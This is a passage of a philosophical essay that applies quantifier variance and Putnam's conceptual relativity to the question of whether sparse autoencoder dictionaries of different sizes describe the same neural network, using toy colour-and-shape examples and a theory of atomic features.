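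Hirsch's thesis is also narrower than Putnam's in that it doesn't cover abstract objects, whereas Putnam applied conceptual relativity to numbers and geometrical points. Jared Warren does extend quantifier variance to mathematics. He thinks it explains why mathematicians can introduce a new kind of object without first finding evidence that such objects exist, as long as their theory of those objects is consistent.

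### Sider's privileged quantifier

Theodore Sider thinks it is trivial that "there is" could have several meanings. Imagine a perfectly logical person who has an opinion about everything and believes that robots are stealing his luggage. We could invent a language in which every sentence means "according to this person, ...". "There is" would follow both rules in this language, because the person believes everything that follows from his beliefs. "There are robots that steal luggage" would also be true in it, even if there were no such robots. Sider thinks the important question is whether one of the possible meanings matches the world better than the others.

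A term that matches the world's structure "carves at the joints". Sider gives the example of a universe filled with solid matter, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. We could truly describe everything by which side of a different plane it is on, but we would miss something important about this universe. Similarly, "electron" groups things that belong together, unlike "electron or dinner jacket".

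Sider argues that physics also needs this notion. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought we could describe spacetime as curved, or as flat with forces that systematically distort objects, and that the choice was a convention. If we think spacetime is *really* curved, we have to say that some geometrical relations belong to the structure of the world and others don't.

Sider's distinctive step is to apply this idea to logical words. He thinks that "something is human" and "something is in North America" describe facts that are alike in a real respect, because each is a case of something being a certain way. He defines ontological realism as the view that "there is" has a single best meaning, one that carves at the joints. On this view, questions about what exists have objective answers, just as questions about electrons do.

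This would also make the dispute about chairs a real one. Following David Lewis, Sider suggests that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on how well the candidate meanings match the world's structure. The nihilist and the universalist both insist that they are speaking strictly and without restriction, so they may both mean existence in the joint-carving sense, even if this makes one of them wrong about chairs. If the world's structure doesn't influence meaning enough for this to work, they can continue the dispute in a new language, which Sider calls Ontologese. They stipulate that its "there is" follows the usual rules and has a joint-carving meaning, if there is one.

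Sider's argument that there is such a meaning extends Quine's advice to believe in the things that our best theories say exist:

1. We should also believe in the structure that corresponds to the basic vocabulary of our best theories.
2. Every serious theory, whether in physics, mathematics, social science or everyday life, uses quantifiers.
3. So we have reason to believe that quantifiers carve at the joints.
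4. Questions in joint-carving terms have objective answers, so questions about what exists have objective answers.

Sider says this argument is not conclusive. Its main weakness is that step 2 shows only that theories need some expression with the role of "there is", and N and U both have one. Sider thinks we should expect a single best meaning for "there is", just as the success of particle physics suggests a single best meaning for "electron". But physicists can test rival theories of electrons, and we could not decide by experiment whether to speak N or U. The argument is therefore better evidence that the world has some structure that quantifiers describe than that one quantifier describes it best.

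Hirsch and Warren have a more general reply to philosophers who ask what exists "in reality". If sentences containing this phrase have clear truth conditions, we can again charitably interpret each side as speaking truly in its own language. Otherwise, the dispute is unclear. This reply works well against someone who only adds "really" to the original question, but less well against Ontologese, whose speakers stipulate that their disputed claims play no part in fixing its meaning. That stipulation can succeed only if the world has a joint-carving quantifier, and the reply doesn't establish whether it does.

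Sider considers the possibility that the most basic quantifier always needs a sortal, as in "there is an F such that ...", which is close to Frege's point about counting. He argues that this wouldn't settle questions about existence. "Person" and "particle" are both sortals, so we could still ask whether there are people in addition to particles arranged personwise. He also points out that strong variance is itself a claim about the structure of the world, and is no easier to establish by observation or by analysing language than his own view. This is a problem for anyone who adopts variance to avoid metaphysics, but it isn't evidence that variance is false.

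Sider accepts modest variance. In *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance* (2023), he agrees with Hirsch that English speakers can truly say "there are chairs". But he thinks the same sentence is false in Ontologese, where, leaving sets aside, only things without parts exist. He and Hirsch disagree about whether there is a better language in which the sentence is false.

### The collapse argument

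Another objection would refute even modest variance if it worked. It uses a proof that J. H. Harris published in 1982. The proof starts with two existential quantifiers in the same language, ∃₁ and ∃₂, that both obey the introduction and elimination rules.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∃₁x Fx | Premise |
| 2 | Fa | Temporary assumption, with *a* as a new name |
| 3 | ∃₂x Fx | From line 2, by introduction for ∃₂ |
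| 4 | ∃₂x Fx | From lines 1 to 3, by elimination for ∃₁ |

Lines 3 and 4 contain the same sentence, but line 3 depends on the assumption that *a* is F, while line 4 depends only on the premise. The elimination rule allows us to drop the assumption because the sentence doesn't mention *a* and we assumed nothing else about *a*. If we swap the two quantifiers, the same steps take us from ∃₂x Fx to ∃₁x Fx. Each therefore implies the other for any F, so there can't be an F in one sense of "there is" and not in the other.

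Rossberg applies the proof to Hirsch's example of a "shmree", an object that consists of a whole tree by day and only its trunk by night. English speakers deny that there are shmrees, but speakers of a more generous language accept them. If we add the more generous quantifier to English, we can prove that there are shmrees in the ordinary sense too. The proof doesn't require English speakers to have a shmree to name, because line 2 is only an assumption, and we can assume that Bob is a centaur without believing in centaurs.

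Hirsch and Warren reply that variance is about quantifiers in different languages. A speaker of N can say that "Bugs is a bunny" is true in U without saying in N that Bugs is a bunny. Similarly, if a language is like English except that "dog" means shark, "dogs live in the water" is true in that language, but that doesn't make it true in English. In their view, the proof is valid when both quantifiers belong to one language, which doesn't threaten variance, and fallacious when one belongs to N and the other to U. In *Quantifier variance without collapse*, Halvorson (2016) adds that variance isn't precise enough for us to expect a simple refutation by formal logic.

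But why couldn't we combine the two languages? In *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance*, Eklund (2021) considers it natural to think, though not obviously true, that two meanings available in different languages can also occur together in one language. Rossberg thinks Hirsch needs them to occur together, because Hirsch says we come to understand an unfamiliar quantifier by starting from our own.

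Warren replies that a speaker of N can understand "there is a chair" in U as "there are some things arranged chairwise". This plural sentence doesn't say of any single thing that it is a chair, so line 2 of the proof never appears. The speaker can understand U this way without adding a second quantifier of the same kind to N.

The other main reply restricts the rules for names. In what logicians call free logic, a name doesn't have to refer to anything that exists. To infer ∃₂x Fx from Fa, we then need another premise:

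∃₂x (x = a)

This premise is that *a* exists in the second sense. Without it, we can't get from line 2 to line 3. Jason Turner proposed this restriction to defend a different view, that there are several ways of existing, such as one for abstract things and another for concrete things. Eklund thinks the restriction suits that view better than quantifier variance, because each of Turner's quantifiers is supposed to cover only some of the things there are.

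Rossberg makes a similar objection to giving each quantifier its own names. The quantifier that covers less then looks like a restricted version of the one that covers more, as when we say "there is no beer" and mean there is none in the fridge. We could also define a quantifier that covers everything either of them covers, and that would look like the real quantifier.

So the argument shows that two quantifiers can't differ in meaning if they share a language and its names and both follow the full rules. It doesn't rule out N and U as separate languages. But defenders of variance have to explain why these meanings can't be combined, and the plural translation is their best explanation.

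### Dorr's newer version

Cian Dorr has developed a version of the collapse argument that doesn't require a combined language. In a 2023 paper, Sider sets out this argument and defends Hirsch's view against it, although Sider himself rejects strong variance.

The argument is about what the quantifiers mean. Let *c* be a concept, such as being a chair. Write N(c) for the proposition that a speaker of N expresses by saying "something is a chair", and U(c) for the proposition that a speaker of U expresses with the same words. (Sider's own example uses a language in which living things exist as well as simples, but this makes no difference to the argument.) For any proposition *p*, let Exp(p) be the concept of being such that *p* is true. If Q is the meaning of any quantifier, the two rules become:

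- **Introduction:** *c* entails Exp(Q(c)).
- **Elimination:** if *c* entails Exp(p), then Q(c) entails *p*.

If the quantifiers of N and U both obey these rules, we can argue:

1. *c* entails Exp(N(c)), by introduction for N.
2. Therefore U(c) entails N(c), by elimination for U, with N(c) as *p*.

Swapping N and U shows that N(c) also entails U(c). The nihilist's "there are chairs" would therefore be true whenever the universalist's is. The earlier reply doesn't help, because we have only discussed the two meanings and haven't moved a sentence from one language to the other.

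Sider suggests that defenders of variance should reject step 1. In U, we can say that there are chairs although the nihilist's sentence "there are chairs" is false. So something's being a chair doesn't entail that there are chairs in the nihilist's sense. The nihilist can make much the same point by saying that some simples are arranged chairwise although there are no chairs.

The nihilist's quantifier still follows a weaker rule, which is that if anything speakers of N recognise is F, then there is an F. Sider argues that this rule is enough to explain how speakers of N reason, since ordinary people reason from whole sentences about particular things, and speakers of N don't accept any sentence describing a particular thing as a chair.

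This saves modest variance but causes a difficulty for the strong form. Dorr's argument implies that all quantifiers that follow the full rules are equivalent. The one that does follow them seems to belong to the most generous language, in which every way of dividing or combining matter gives an object. Sider replies that this is only a logical privilege, since the most generous quantifier is sensitive to every relevant distinction but might still not capture what really exists. The reply is consistent, but it means that the languages aren't equal in every respect. Someone who thinks the fullest list of objects is the correct one could take this as support.

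Sider's reply is also designed for languages that differ over how to combine or divide the same basic things. When a language instead adds new kinds of thing, such as numbers or the directions of lines, he suggests that the languages may not share the stock of concepts that Dorr's argument requires.

Warren agrees that Dorr's argument differs significantly from the older one and needs a new response, and he addresses it in *Quantifier Variance, Semantic Collapse, and "Genuine" Quantifiers* (2021). Both collapse arguments depend on what counts as a quantifier, so a defender of variance needs a clear standard for this.

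### Is quantifier variance incoherent?

Finn and Bueno (2018) argue in *Quantifier Variance Dissolved* that quantifier variance is incoherent however we interpret it. They first argue that quantifiers don't differ in meaning just because they cover different things. "Some" means "some of the things under discussion" whether we are discussing cats or numbers, just as "and" keeps its meaning when it joins different sentences.

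Hirsch and Warren describe quantifier variance as a difference in the truth conditions of whole sentences, because they agree that it can't be a difference in what the quantifiers cover. A nihilist can't say that the universalist's quantifier covers chairs as well as simples, since that would imply that there are chairs. As Sider explains, nobody can truly say "this collection contains everything, but another collection contains something more".

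The next possibility is that the quantifiers follow different rules. Finn and Bueno say that this would turn variance into logical pluralism, the view that more than one system of logic is correct. It would also contradict Hirsch, who says that the logical rules stay the same. But there is a third possibility, since the sentence "there are chairs" can have different truth conditions in N and U even if speakers of both languages reason by the same rules.

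Finn and Bueno also argue that "some" has nothing to do with existence. We might say of the characters in a dictionary of legends that some exist and some don't. If "some" meant "there exist some", then "some don't" would be a contradiction. They would therefore express existence with a separate predicate. This is a problem for the name "quantifier variance" more than for the idea, because people might also have different predicates for existence. Finn and Bueno recognize this possibility but doubt that it could serve the purpose quantifier variance was meant to serve.

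Their charge of internal inconsistency is that comparing all these languages and translating between them would require a privileged language with a quantifier that covers everything, and Hirsch says there isn't one. But we don't need a third language to translate French into English. A nihilist can translate U into N using plural expressions, and a universalist can translate N into U by adding "with no smaller parts". The objection establishes only that the language we translate into must be rich enough. If it isn't, the translation fails, and we have no reason to call the two languages equivalent.

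### What exactly is the thesis?

Matti Eklund thinks people have used the name "quantifier variance" for several different theses. One is only that there are languages like N and U, in which each side's characteristic claims are true. Another adds that "there is" is an unrestricted existential quantifier in both languages. The distinction between these theses is different from the one between modest and strong variance, which concerns whether one language is better than another.

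The additional claim is hard to state in either language. If we speak N and use Warren's plural translation, we interpret "there is a table" in U as a statement about several things, so we don't interpret U as having another unrestricted quantifier for single things. If we speak U, "there is" in N looks like a restricted quantifier that covers only simples. Hirsch and Warren are willing to talk about "quantifier-like expressions" instead, since they care only about the role these expressions play. Eklund thinks Hirsch's statements of the view generally require only the first thesis.

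Eklund and John Hawthorne raise the same issue in an argument about reference. On the standard approach to meaning, "Bugs is a bunny" is true in U only if "Bugs" refers to something that is a bunny. But a speaker of N thinks there are no bunnies for "Bugs" to refer to, and so seems unable to explain how the sentence could be true. Hirsch and Warren answer that a speaker of N can use set theory to assign other things to the names in U, so that all the right sentences come out true. Eklund objects that the names in U then refer to things N's speakers already accept, so U's speakers no longer seem to recognise more things than N's speakers do. The reply therefore supports the claim that both languages are possible, but gives less support to the claim that their speakers have different and equally good concepts of existence.

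Eklund also asks what each thesis would show. A thesis that shows only that some philosophers happen to be talking past each other leaves open whether they could have a real dispute in a better language, as Sider thinks they could. The claim that no meaning of "there is" is privileged would be more important, but it depends on being able to say what makes an expression a quantifier.

Eklund now prefers a third thesis, that a language with our concept of existence is only one of many that describe the world equally well, and that the others may contain nothing that means "there is". The collapse arguments have much less force against this thesis, because the words in the other languages don't have to follow the rules for quantifiers. Sider could still object that any fundamental description needs our concept of existence. But if Eklund is right, some equally good descriptions may not include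 a number of objects at all, because speakers of a language without counterparts to "there is" and "every" would have to state the same facts without counting objects in this way.

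## Whether two dictionaries are equivalent descriptions of one network

Two dictionaries of different sizes look like a good candidate for conceptual relativity, since they list different numbers of features for the same network. Hirsch and Warren suggest something similar, extending quantifier variance to the things that cognitive science posits. But no published work seems to apply Putnam's or Hirsch's views to dictionaries, so the comparison is this report's own.

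The closest published argument comes from Williams and colleagues, who criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. They think this assumption is largely why researchers treat feature splitting as a problem. They prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that we often need several overlapping models for different purposes, and would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and control the network. This view is closer to Putnam's conceptual pluralism than to his conceptual relativity, which requires that the two dictionaries be translatable into each other. Pluralism has no such requirement.

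In *Equivalence*, an essay from 1983, Putnam (2010) calls the relation between equivalent theories "cognitive equivalence". He is mainly interested in theories that contradict each other when taken literally. As Marvan explains it, two theories are equivalent only if we can define the terms of each in the language of the other, so that the theorems of each become theorems of the other. They must also describe the same situation, and predict and explain it equally well.

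A dictionary yields statements, such as "this latent has an activation of 3 on this input", although it isn't itself a theory. We can therefore call two dictionaries intertranslatable if there is a rule for calculating each one's activations from the other's.

### Translating between six latents and nine

The example of the coloured shapes is simple enough to check completely. One dictionary has six latents, for three colours and three shapes, and the other has nine, for the combinations. Suppose that every input shows one coloured shape, and count each latent's activation as 1 when what it stands for is present. We can then translate the nine latents into the six by adding:

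blue = blue circle + blue square + blue triangle

square = red square + green square + blue square

To translate in the other direction, we take the smaller of two activations:

blue square = min(blue, square)

If the input is a blue square, "blue" and "square" are both 1, so "blue square" is 1. "Blue circle" is 0 because "circle" is 0. The rules work for all nine possible inputs, and translating from one dictionary to the other and back always returns the original activations.

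We can picture the nine activations as a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The six activations are the row and column totals. When only one cell contains a 1, we can identify that cell from the totals, so the two dictionaries carry the same information.

A dictionary with absorption can also be translated exactly into one without it. In the calculation with "starts with S" and "short", full absorption turns the general latent into one for words that start with S *other than* "short". Adding the activation of the "short" latent to that of the new latent gives the original general latent's activation, and subtracting it from the original gives the new one. Both dictionaries have two latents, so they differ in which features there are but not in how many.

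### Two shapes at once

The translation between the six latents and the nine breaks down when an input shows two shapes. If the network simply adds up the directions, a blue circle and a red square give the activation vector

x = blue + circle + red + square

If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for each color and shape, a blue square and a red circle give the same vector as a red square and a blue circle, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make this point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* with a duck and a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is perched on the other.

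In the dictionary of six, there is one way to describe this vector, with four active latents. In the dictionary of nine, there are two equally good ways:

| Latent or total | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | 1 |
| Total for blue | 1 | 1 |
| Total for red | 1 | 1 |
| Total for circle | 1 | 1 |
| Total for square | 1 | 1 |

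Both readings have two active latents, no reconstruction error and the same sparsity penalty, so the training objective does not favour either. In general, the grid has nine cells, but the totals give only five independent facts about them, because the colour totals and the shape totals must add up to the same number. That leaves four amounts undetermined. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* describes the same problem in standard sparse autoencoders, where one dictionary can be used to explain the same activations in several ways with equal sparsity and error.

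An encoder can't determine which reading is right, because it receives only the vector, which is the same for both scenes. The encoder that worked perfectly for single shapes fully activates every latent whose colour and shape are both present, so here all four latents fire and the reconstruction is exactly twice as long as it should be.

For this kind of input, the vector at this layer doesn't contain information about which colour goes with which shape. The longer list, with nine latents, seems to add this information if we read its labels as claims about the picture, because "blue circle" pairs a colour with a shape.

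The dictionary of nine also cannot exactly reconstruct an input that has a colour but no shape, such as pure blue, though the dictionary of six can. The most accurate reconstruction of pure blue with the nine latents activates each of the three blue ones at a quarter of full strength. This recovers three quarters of the blue but adds a quarter of each shape, for a squared error of 0.25 on a vector of length one. So the two dictionaries are equivalent for single coloured shapes, but not for everything the network might represent.

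### When the network keeps track of which goes with which

Many networks probably do more than add directions together. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several mechanisms that would preserve the pairing. In one of the simplest, the network transforms the vector *x* for one object with a matrix *A* and the vector *y* for another with a different matrix *B*, and then adds the results:

r = Ax + By

Now the two scenes have different vectors. The blue circle and red square give A(blue + circle) + B(red + square), and the blue square and red circle give A(blue + square) + B(red + circle). If *A* and *B* are random rotations, the directions for the two positions are nearly at right angles, and a sparse autoencoder could recover them.

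A dictionary of simple latents would then need 12 latents, because it needs a "blue" for each position, and a dictionary of combinations would need 18. The two would again translate exactly into each other, as long as each position holds only one coloured shape. A language model can also keep the objects in the activation vectors of different tokens, and then we may have to look at several vectors together to find out how the objects are related.

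Alternatively, the combination may have its own representation. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks encode the identity of features and their integration in two complementary spaces, compressed into the same activations. If something like this is true of colours and shapes, the vector for a blue square contains more than the sum of the vectors for blue and square, and a dictionary with only the six simple latents is incomplete.

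We can't tell whether two dictionaries are equivalent from their lists of labels. It depends on how the network represents combinations, which has to be found by experiment. Putnam's translation similarly depended on whether matter has smallest parts.

### Whether real dictionaries have the same content

Putnam's argument requires that the two descriptions "convey the same information" (quoted in *Putnam, Equivalence, Realism*). This is hard to check in philosophers' examples because nobody can describe the facts without using one of the two descriptions. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that Putnam needs some basic facts, or "worldly dough", for the descriptions to be about.

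A neural network's activation vector is the same list of numbers whichever dictionary we use to describe it, so we can measure how much each dictionary leaves out. This makes equivalence easier to test than in Putnam's example of bosons and fermions, where Marvan could not show that the two descriptions concern the same system.

Most of the dictionaries that researchers have compared fail this test. In the experiments by Leask and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, the dictionaries didn't convey the same information about the network. The largest had less than half the reconstruction error of the smallest. When the language model had to predict text using the reconstructions, the smallest dictionary preserved 91.5% of the benefit that the real activations provide over setting them to zero, and the largest preserved 98%.

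If Carnap had overlooked x₃ and counted two objects in Putnam's miniature world, we would say that he had missed one, not that he had a different conceptual scheme. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary has no close match for the "make sure" latent, and this seems to be the same kind of omission.

Feature splitting can also involve a loss of information. If we know the activations of the three narrower base64 latents, we can work out whether a token is part of a base64 string. But if we know only that the broad latent is active, we can't tell whether the token consists of letters or digits. We can therefore translate from the larger dictionary to the smaller one but not back, unless other latents in the smaller dictionary provide the missing information.

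Two dictionaries may sometimes be equivalent descriptions of one network. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that latents in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B often fire together in clusters, especially in small dictionaries, and that these clusters map out interpretable regions of activation space. A combination of latents in a small dictionary might therefore represent what a single latent represents in a larger one. Comparing the dictionaries one latent at a time would then make the smaller one look less complete than it is.

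Comparing reconstructions avoids this mistake, since a reconstruction includes the contributions of all the active latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents with similar ones from a larger dictionary, the reconstruction error still fell on average. Many of the finer divisions therefore seem to contain information that the coarser ones lack.

Nobody has shown that we can fully translate a latent like the one for Einstein into latents for science, Germany and fame. There is more reason to expect a translation in cases of composition, because the "blue square" latent in the toy example is just a mixture of two directions. But the meta-SAE left almost half of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions unexplained, though some of that may be due to its own limits.

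Equal reconstruction error wouldn't be enough for equivalence either, because two dictionaries can have the same average error but miss different things. They can also match on the training data but not on other inputs. If that data had no blue triangles, for example, only the dictionary of six could describe one. They would then fail Putnam's requirement of equal predictive power, even if they were equally accurate on every input the experimenters had used.

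### What the noun "feature" contributes

For single coloured shapes, though, the translation is exact and neither dictionary leaves anything out. Is this a case of conceptual relativity? Someone who counts six features and someone who counts nine agree about all the directions in activation space, even though they seem to disagree about what exists. The space contains a direction for blue, a direction for square, a direction halfway between them and infinitely many others. Someone who counts six features can say, "There is a direction for blue squares, but I don't call it a feature."

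The two people use different criteria for what to count, so their disagreement seems to be about the sortal "feature" rather than about "there is".

The philosopher John Searle interprets Putnam's own example in this way in a review of a book by Boghossian in The New York Review of Books. He compares the choice between three and seven objects to counting the guests at a dinner party. We can answer "eight people" or "four couples", but that doesn't mean there is no fact about who came.

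This isn't a convincing reply to Putnam, for the same reason that his example differs from Frege's packs and cards. But Searle's comparison works very well for features. Six is the number of simple properties and nine is the number of combinations, so the two totals can both be right.

Quantifier variance works differently, because a nihilist can't describe the universalist as counting additional things. In his paper on the new collapse argument, Sider explains that Hirsch does not treat the "smaller" meanings of "there is" as mere restrictions of a largest one. The two lists of features, however, are restrictions of the collection of all directions, which both sides accept. By this standard, they are a case of ambiguity rather than quantifier variance.

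The word "feature" is ambiguous in other ways too. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that some features might correspond to whole propositions, and others to attitudes such as goals or probabilities. "Paris", "Paris is in France" and "the aim of talking about Paris" would then be different kinds of feature. Researchers could agree about everything a network does and still count different numbers of features because they disagree about which kinds to include.

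The network that stores two objects in different positions raises a similar problem. Wattenberg and Viégas show that if each position uses the same *m* features, a dictionary-learning method will probably find 2*m* directions. They call the duplicates "echo" features, because each pair stands for one concept. The pair for blue, for example, has one content but two vehicles, the directions that represent it, and these might affect the network's output differently. The network has *m* features if we count contents and 2*m* if we count vehicles. Wattenberg and Viégas don't know how common this duplication is in real networks, though they think the design of language models makes it plausible.

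Hirsch and Warren describe a similar view, common among philosophers, that "bald" is vague because it could mean various things and our usage doesn't decide between them. We don't conclude from this that the number of hairs on someone's head depends on a conceptual scheme. If "feature" is undecided in the same way, researchers can solve the problem by saying more precisely what they want to count.

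### Whether two parts make a further part

The best reply is that a feature has to do something in the network's computation, because researchers look for features in order to find the parts of that computation. Deciding to count a direction isn't enough to make it a feature, since a direction exists geometrically whether or not the network uses it.

Suppose we agree that "blue" and "square" are two such parts. Whether they make up a further part, "blue square", is the same sort of question as whether x₁ and x₂ have a sum. One person says there are only the two parts, and another says there is also a third, made up of them. We can translate "the blue square part is active" as "the blue part and the square part are both active". Replacing "feature" with "part" doesn't remove the disagreement, because the two people can mean the same thing by "part" and still disagree about which parts exist.

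Williams and colleagues' discussion of mechanisms gives some support to the person who accepts the larger part. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a single activity in one explanation, and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues don't think the smaller mechanism has to be more real. But biologists who count neurons don't deny that there are ion channels, so this example is closer to conceptual pluralism than to a dispute over whether sums exist.

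An opponent could say that we should accept "blue square" as a part only if we need it to explain something. Raatikainen says much the same about sums in general, which he would accept, at least tentatively, if science could not do without them. With a network, we can look at what the later layers do. Suppose a later neuron computes

ReLU(blue + square − 1)

For single shapes, the neuron outputs 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else. Someone who accepts only the simple parts can explain this apparent evidence for the combination by saying that "blue" and "square" *together* make the neuron fire. This plural description gives exactly the same predictions as one that includes the combination, so no experiment on the neuron could favour either description.

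This is a good candidate for real conceptual relativity, because both sides agree about the vectors, the weights and the effects of every intervention, and disagree only about whether two parts make a third. The same neuron can also help to settle whether a network keeps track of which colour goes with which shape. On an input with a blue circle and a red square, "blue" and "square" are both present, so the neuron would fire although there is no blue square. If a network makes mistakes like this, that is evidence that it doesn't keep track of the pairings.

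However, disagreement about sums explains very little about why actual dictionaries differ. If we start with the six simple features and accept every sum, as the Polish logician does, we get 2⁶ − 1 = 63 objects. Fifteen of them are sums of two features, including "red + blue" and "circle + square". The dictionary of nine contains only the nine sums that combine a colour with a shape, and none of the six simple features. This selection comes from the sparsity penalty and from the fact that every training image showed one colour and one shape, not from any theory of parts and wholes.

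The geometry is also asymmetrical, because we can construct all nine combined directions by adding simple ones but can't construct the simple ones from the combined ones, even by subtracting. Every combined direction contains equal amounts of colour and shape, so any mixture of them does too, whereas pure blue contains no shape. If the network sometimes represents a colour alone, that is a reason to treat the six simple directions as more basic, just as Carnap's three individuals are more basic than their sums.

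### Relativity, ambiguity and missing information

Disagreements about the number of features can therefore have very different causes, and they call for different responses.

| Question | Source of the disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do "blue" and "square" make up a further part of the computation? | Conceptual relativity | Nothing, if both sides already agree about how the parts behave |
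| Is the direction halfway between "blue" and "square" a feature? | Ambiguity | A definition of "feature" |
| Is "blue" one feature or two if the network stores it in two positions? | Ambiguity | A decision to count contents or vehicles |
| Does the network represent "make sure", although the smaller dictionary has no latent for it? | Missing information in the dictionary | Measuring what the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
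| Does the vector stand for a blue circle and a red square, or for a blue square and a red circle? | Missing information in the vector | Nothing in this vector, but perhaps the vectors of other tokens |

Two real dictionaries will usually differ for several of these reasons at once. For example, the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary had many latents that carried information missing from the smallest dictionary, and others that looked like splits or compositions of the smallest dictionary's latents. We can't set aside the missing information and treat the remaining differences as conceptual relativity, because the finer latents often add some information too.

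Dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point may come closer to equivalence. In the experiments with 96 dictionaries, even the unstable latents spanned much the same region from one run to the next. But two sets of directions can span the same region even when we can't work out the sparse activations of one from those of the other, so this doesn't show that the dictionaries can be translated into each other. The artificial version of that experiment also had a correct answer, and the dictionaries missed it. So even if two dictionaries describe a network equally well, one may match the network's own features better.

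Relativity about sums doesn't extend to the number of simples, because the nihilist and the universalist agree on it. If a network has features that don't divide into others, people who disagree about whether "blue square" is a further part could still agree on the number of these atomic features.

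## The case for a definite set of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that language models have features that don't divide into others, which they call atoms. On their theory, dictionaries of different sizes contain different features because each includes only part of the same set of atoms, starting with the most common.

### What the theory assumes

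Peng and colleagues study embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Write f(x) for the vector of a text *x*. Their postulate is

f(x) = Az(x)

*A* has M columns, each a direction of length one. *z(x)* is a list of M strengths, at most K of them positive and the rest zero. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the strengths for tennis, each player and events in England might be positive, and nearly all the others would be zero.

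This looks like the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, but here the equation is exact, and M and K are facts about the model that the experimenter doesn't choose. The theory also needs the directions to be sufficiently independent. For some fixed γ above zero, every list *v* with at most 2K non-zero entries must satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

Two different lists with at most K active atoms differ in at most 2K entries, so *A* maps them to different vectors. The vector therefore determines which atoms are active, even if there are far more atoms than dimensions.

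### Why a rival list costs more

The first theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes every text exactly. It requires *z* to be "rich", which means that for every set of K atoms, texts must mix those atoms in so many different proportions that no finite number of smaller flat spaces contains all the mixtures. If K is 2, the mixtures of any two atoms must not all fit on a finite number of lines through the origin.

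Given richness, an exact dictionary needs at least K active latents on some texts. If it has M latents and never has more than K active at once, its latents are the atoms, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than M latents, at least 2K of them must be active on some texts.

A small example shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose three atoms lie in one plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and only one is active at a time. Two latents, at 0 and 90 degrees, can describe all three, but the atom at 45 degrees needs both latents.

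The proof starts with any K atoms. Each text that uses only these atoms activates one of finitely many sets of latents in the rival dictionary. By richness, the mixtures don't fit into finitely many smaller spaces, so one of these sets must span the whole space of the K atoms, which takes at least K latents. If the rival never uses more than K, that set spans exactly the same space as the atoms. If two sets of atoms have only "tennis" in common, their spaces meet in the tennis line. The matching sets of latents must also meet there, so one latent must point in the tennis direction.

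This part of the argument doesn't depend on how many latents the rival dictionary has, so any larger exact dictionary that meets the same independence condition and never uses more than K latents also contains every atom, and its extra latents never fire. Splitting features therefore can't produce a longer list that is equally economical.

To deal with smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the latents needed to build it. They show that if a rival dictionary uses fewer than 2K latents at a time, each atom can be paired with a latent of its own, so the rival must have at least M latents. They also prove that a smaller dictionary usually needs far more than 2K active latents. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, for almost every choice of atomic directions, a dictionary with 10% fewer latents than atoms would need at least 309 active latents on some texts. They checked the results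 with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

### How the coloured shapes escape

The theorem doesn't apply to the images of coloured shapes, because they aren't rich. Some pairs of features never occur together, since no image is both red and blue. Each feature is also either absent or at full strength, so "blue" and "square" occur together in only one mixture, which lies along the direction of the "blue square" latent. The dictionary of nine coloured shapes therefore isn't a counterexample, even though it describes every image exactly with one active latent and the dictionary of three colours and three shapes needs two.

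The all-or-nothing strengths matter more. Suppose an image could have any two of the six features, including two colours, but always at full strength. A dictionary of 15 latents, one for each pair, would still describe every image with one active latent.

Suppose instead that the colours exclude one another but the strengths vary. If *c* is the direction for blue and *s* the direction for square, a pale blue square might have the vector 0.5c + s. The "blue square" latent's closest approximation is 0.75c + 0.75s, with a squared error of 0.125. Other shades need other proportions, and no finite number of combined latents matches them all exactly.

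An older theorem, from Garfinkle and Hillar's *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), confirms that exclusive colours aren't the problem. It doesn't require every set of K atoms to occur. Each atom need only belong to the same number of the sets that do occur, and the sets containing a given atom must have no other atom in common. The pairs of a colour and a shape meet both conditions, because each colour and each shape belongs to three pairs, and the pairs containing blue, for example, share only blue. Given sixteen images of each pair in different proportions, 144 in all, any dictionary of six latents that described each image exactly with at most two active would have to consist of the colours and shapes.

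The number of examples in Garfinkle and Hillar's general bound grows very quickly, reaching around 10⁸⁵ for 4,096 atoms with 32 active at a time. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

If K is greater than 1, no finite collection of texts is rich in the sense Peng and colleagues need, because we can always draw one line through each vector. Dorrell arrived at dictionaries with one latent for each data point in this way. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies to an idealized, unlimited range of inputs. That idealization is reasonable if the strengths of a network's features vary separately, which we have to establish by examining the network.

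### The most common atoms first

Real dictionaries are only approximate, and they may have far fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, the recovery principle, for this case. They assume that every text has exactly K active atoms, that the strengths of those atoms vary over their whole range, and that no atom is almost always accompanied by a particular other atom. The theorem applies to a dictionary that has *m* latents, uses at most K at a time, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

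Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom *i* is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the *m*-th. The dictionary is guaranteed to recover atom *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

*C* depends on how accurate the recovery has to be, but not on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms.

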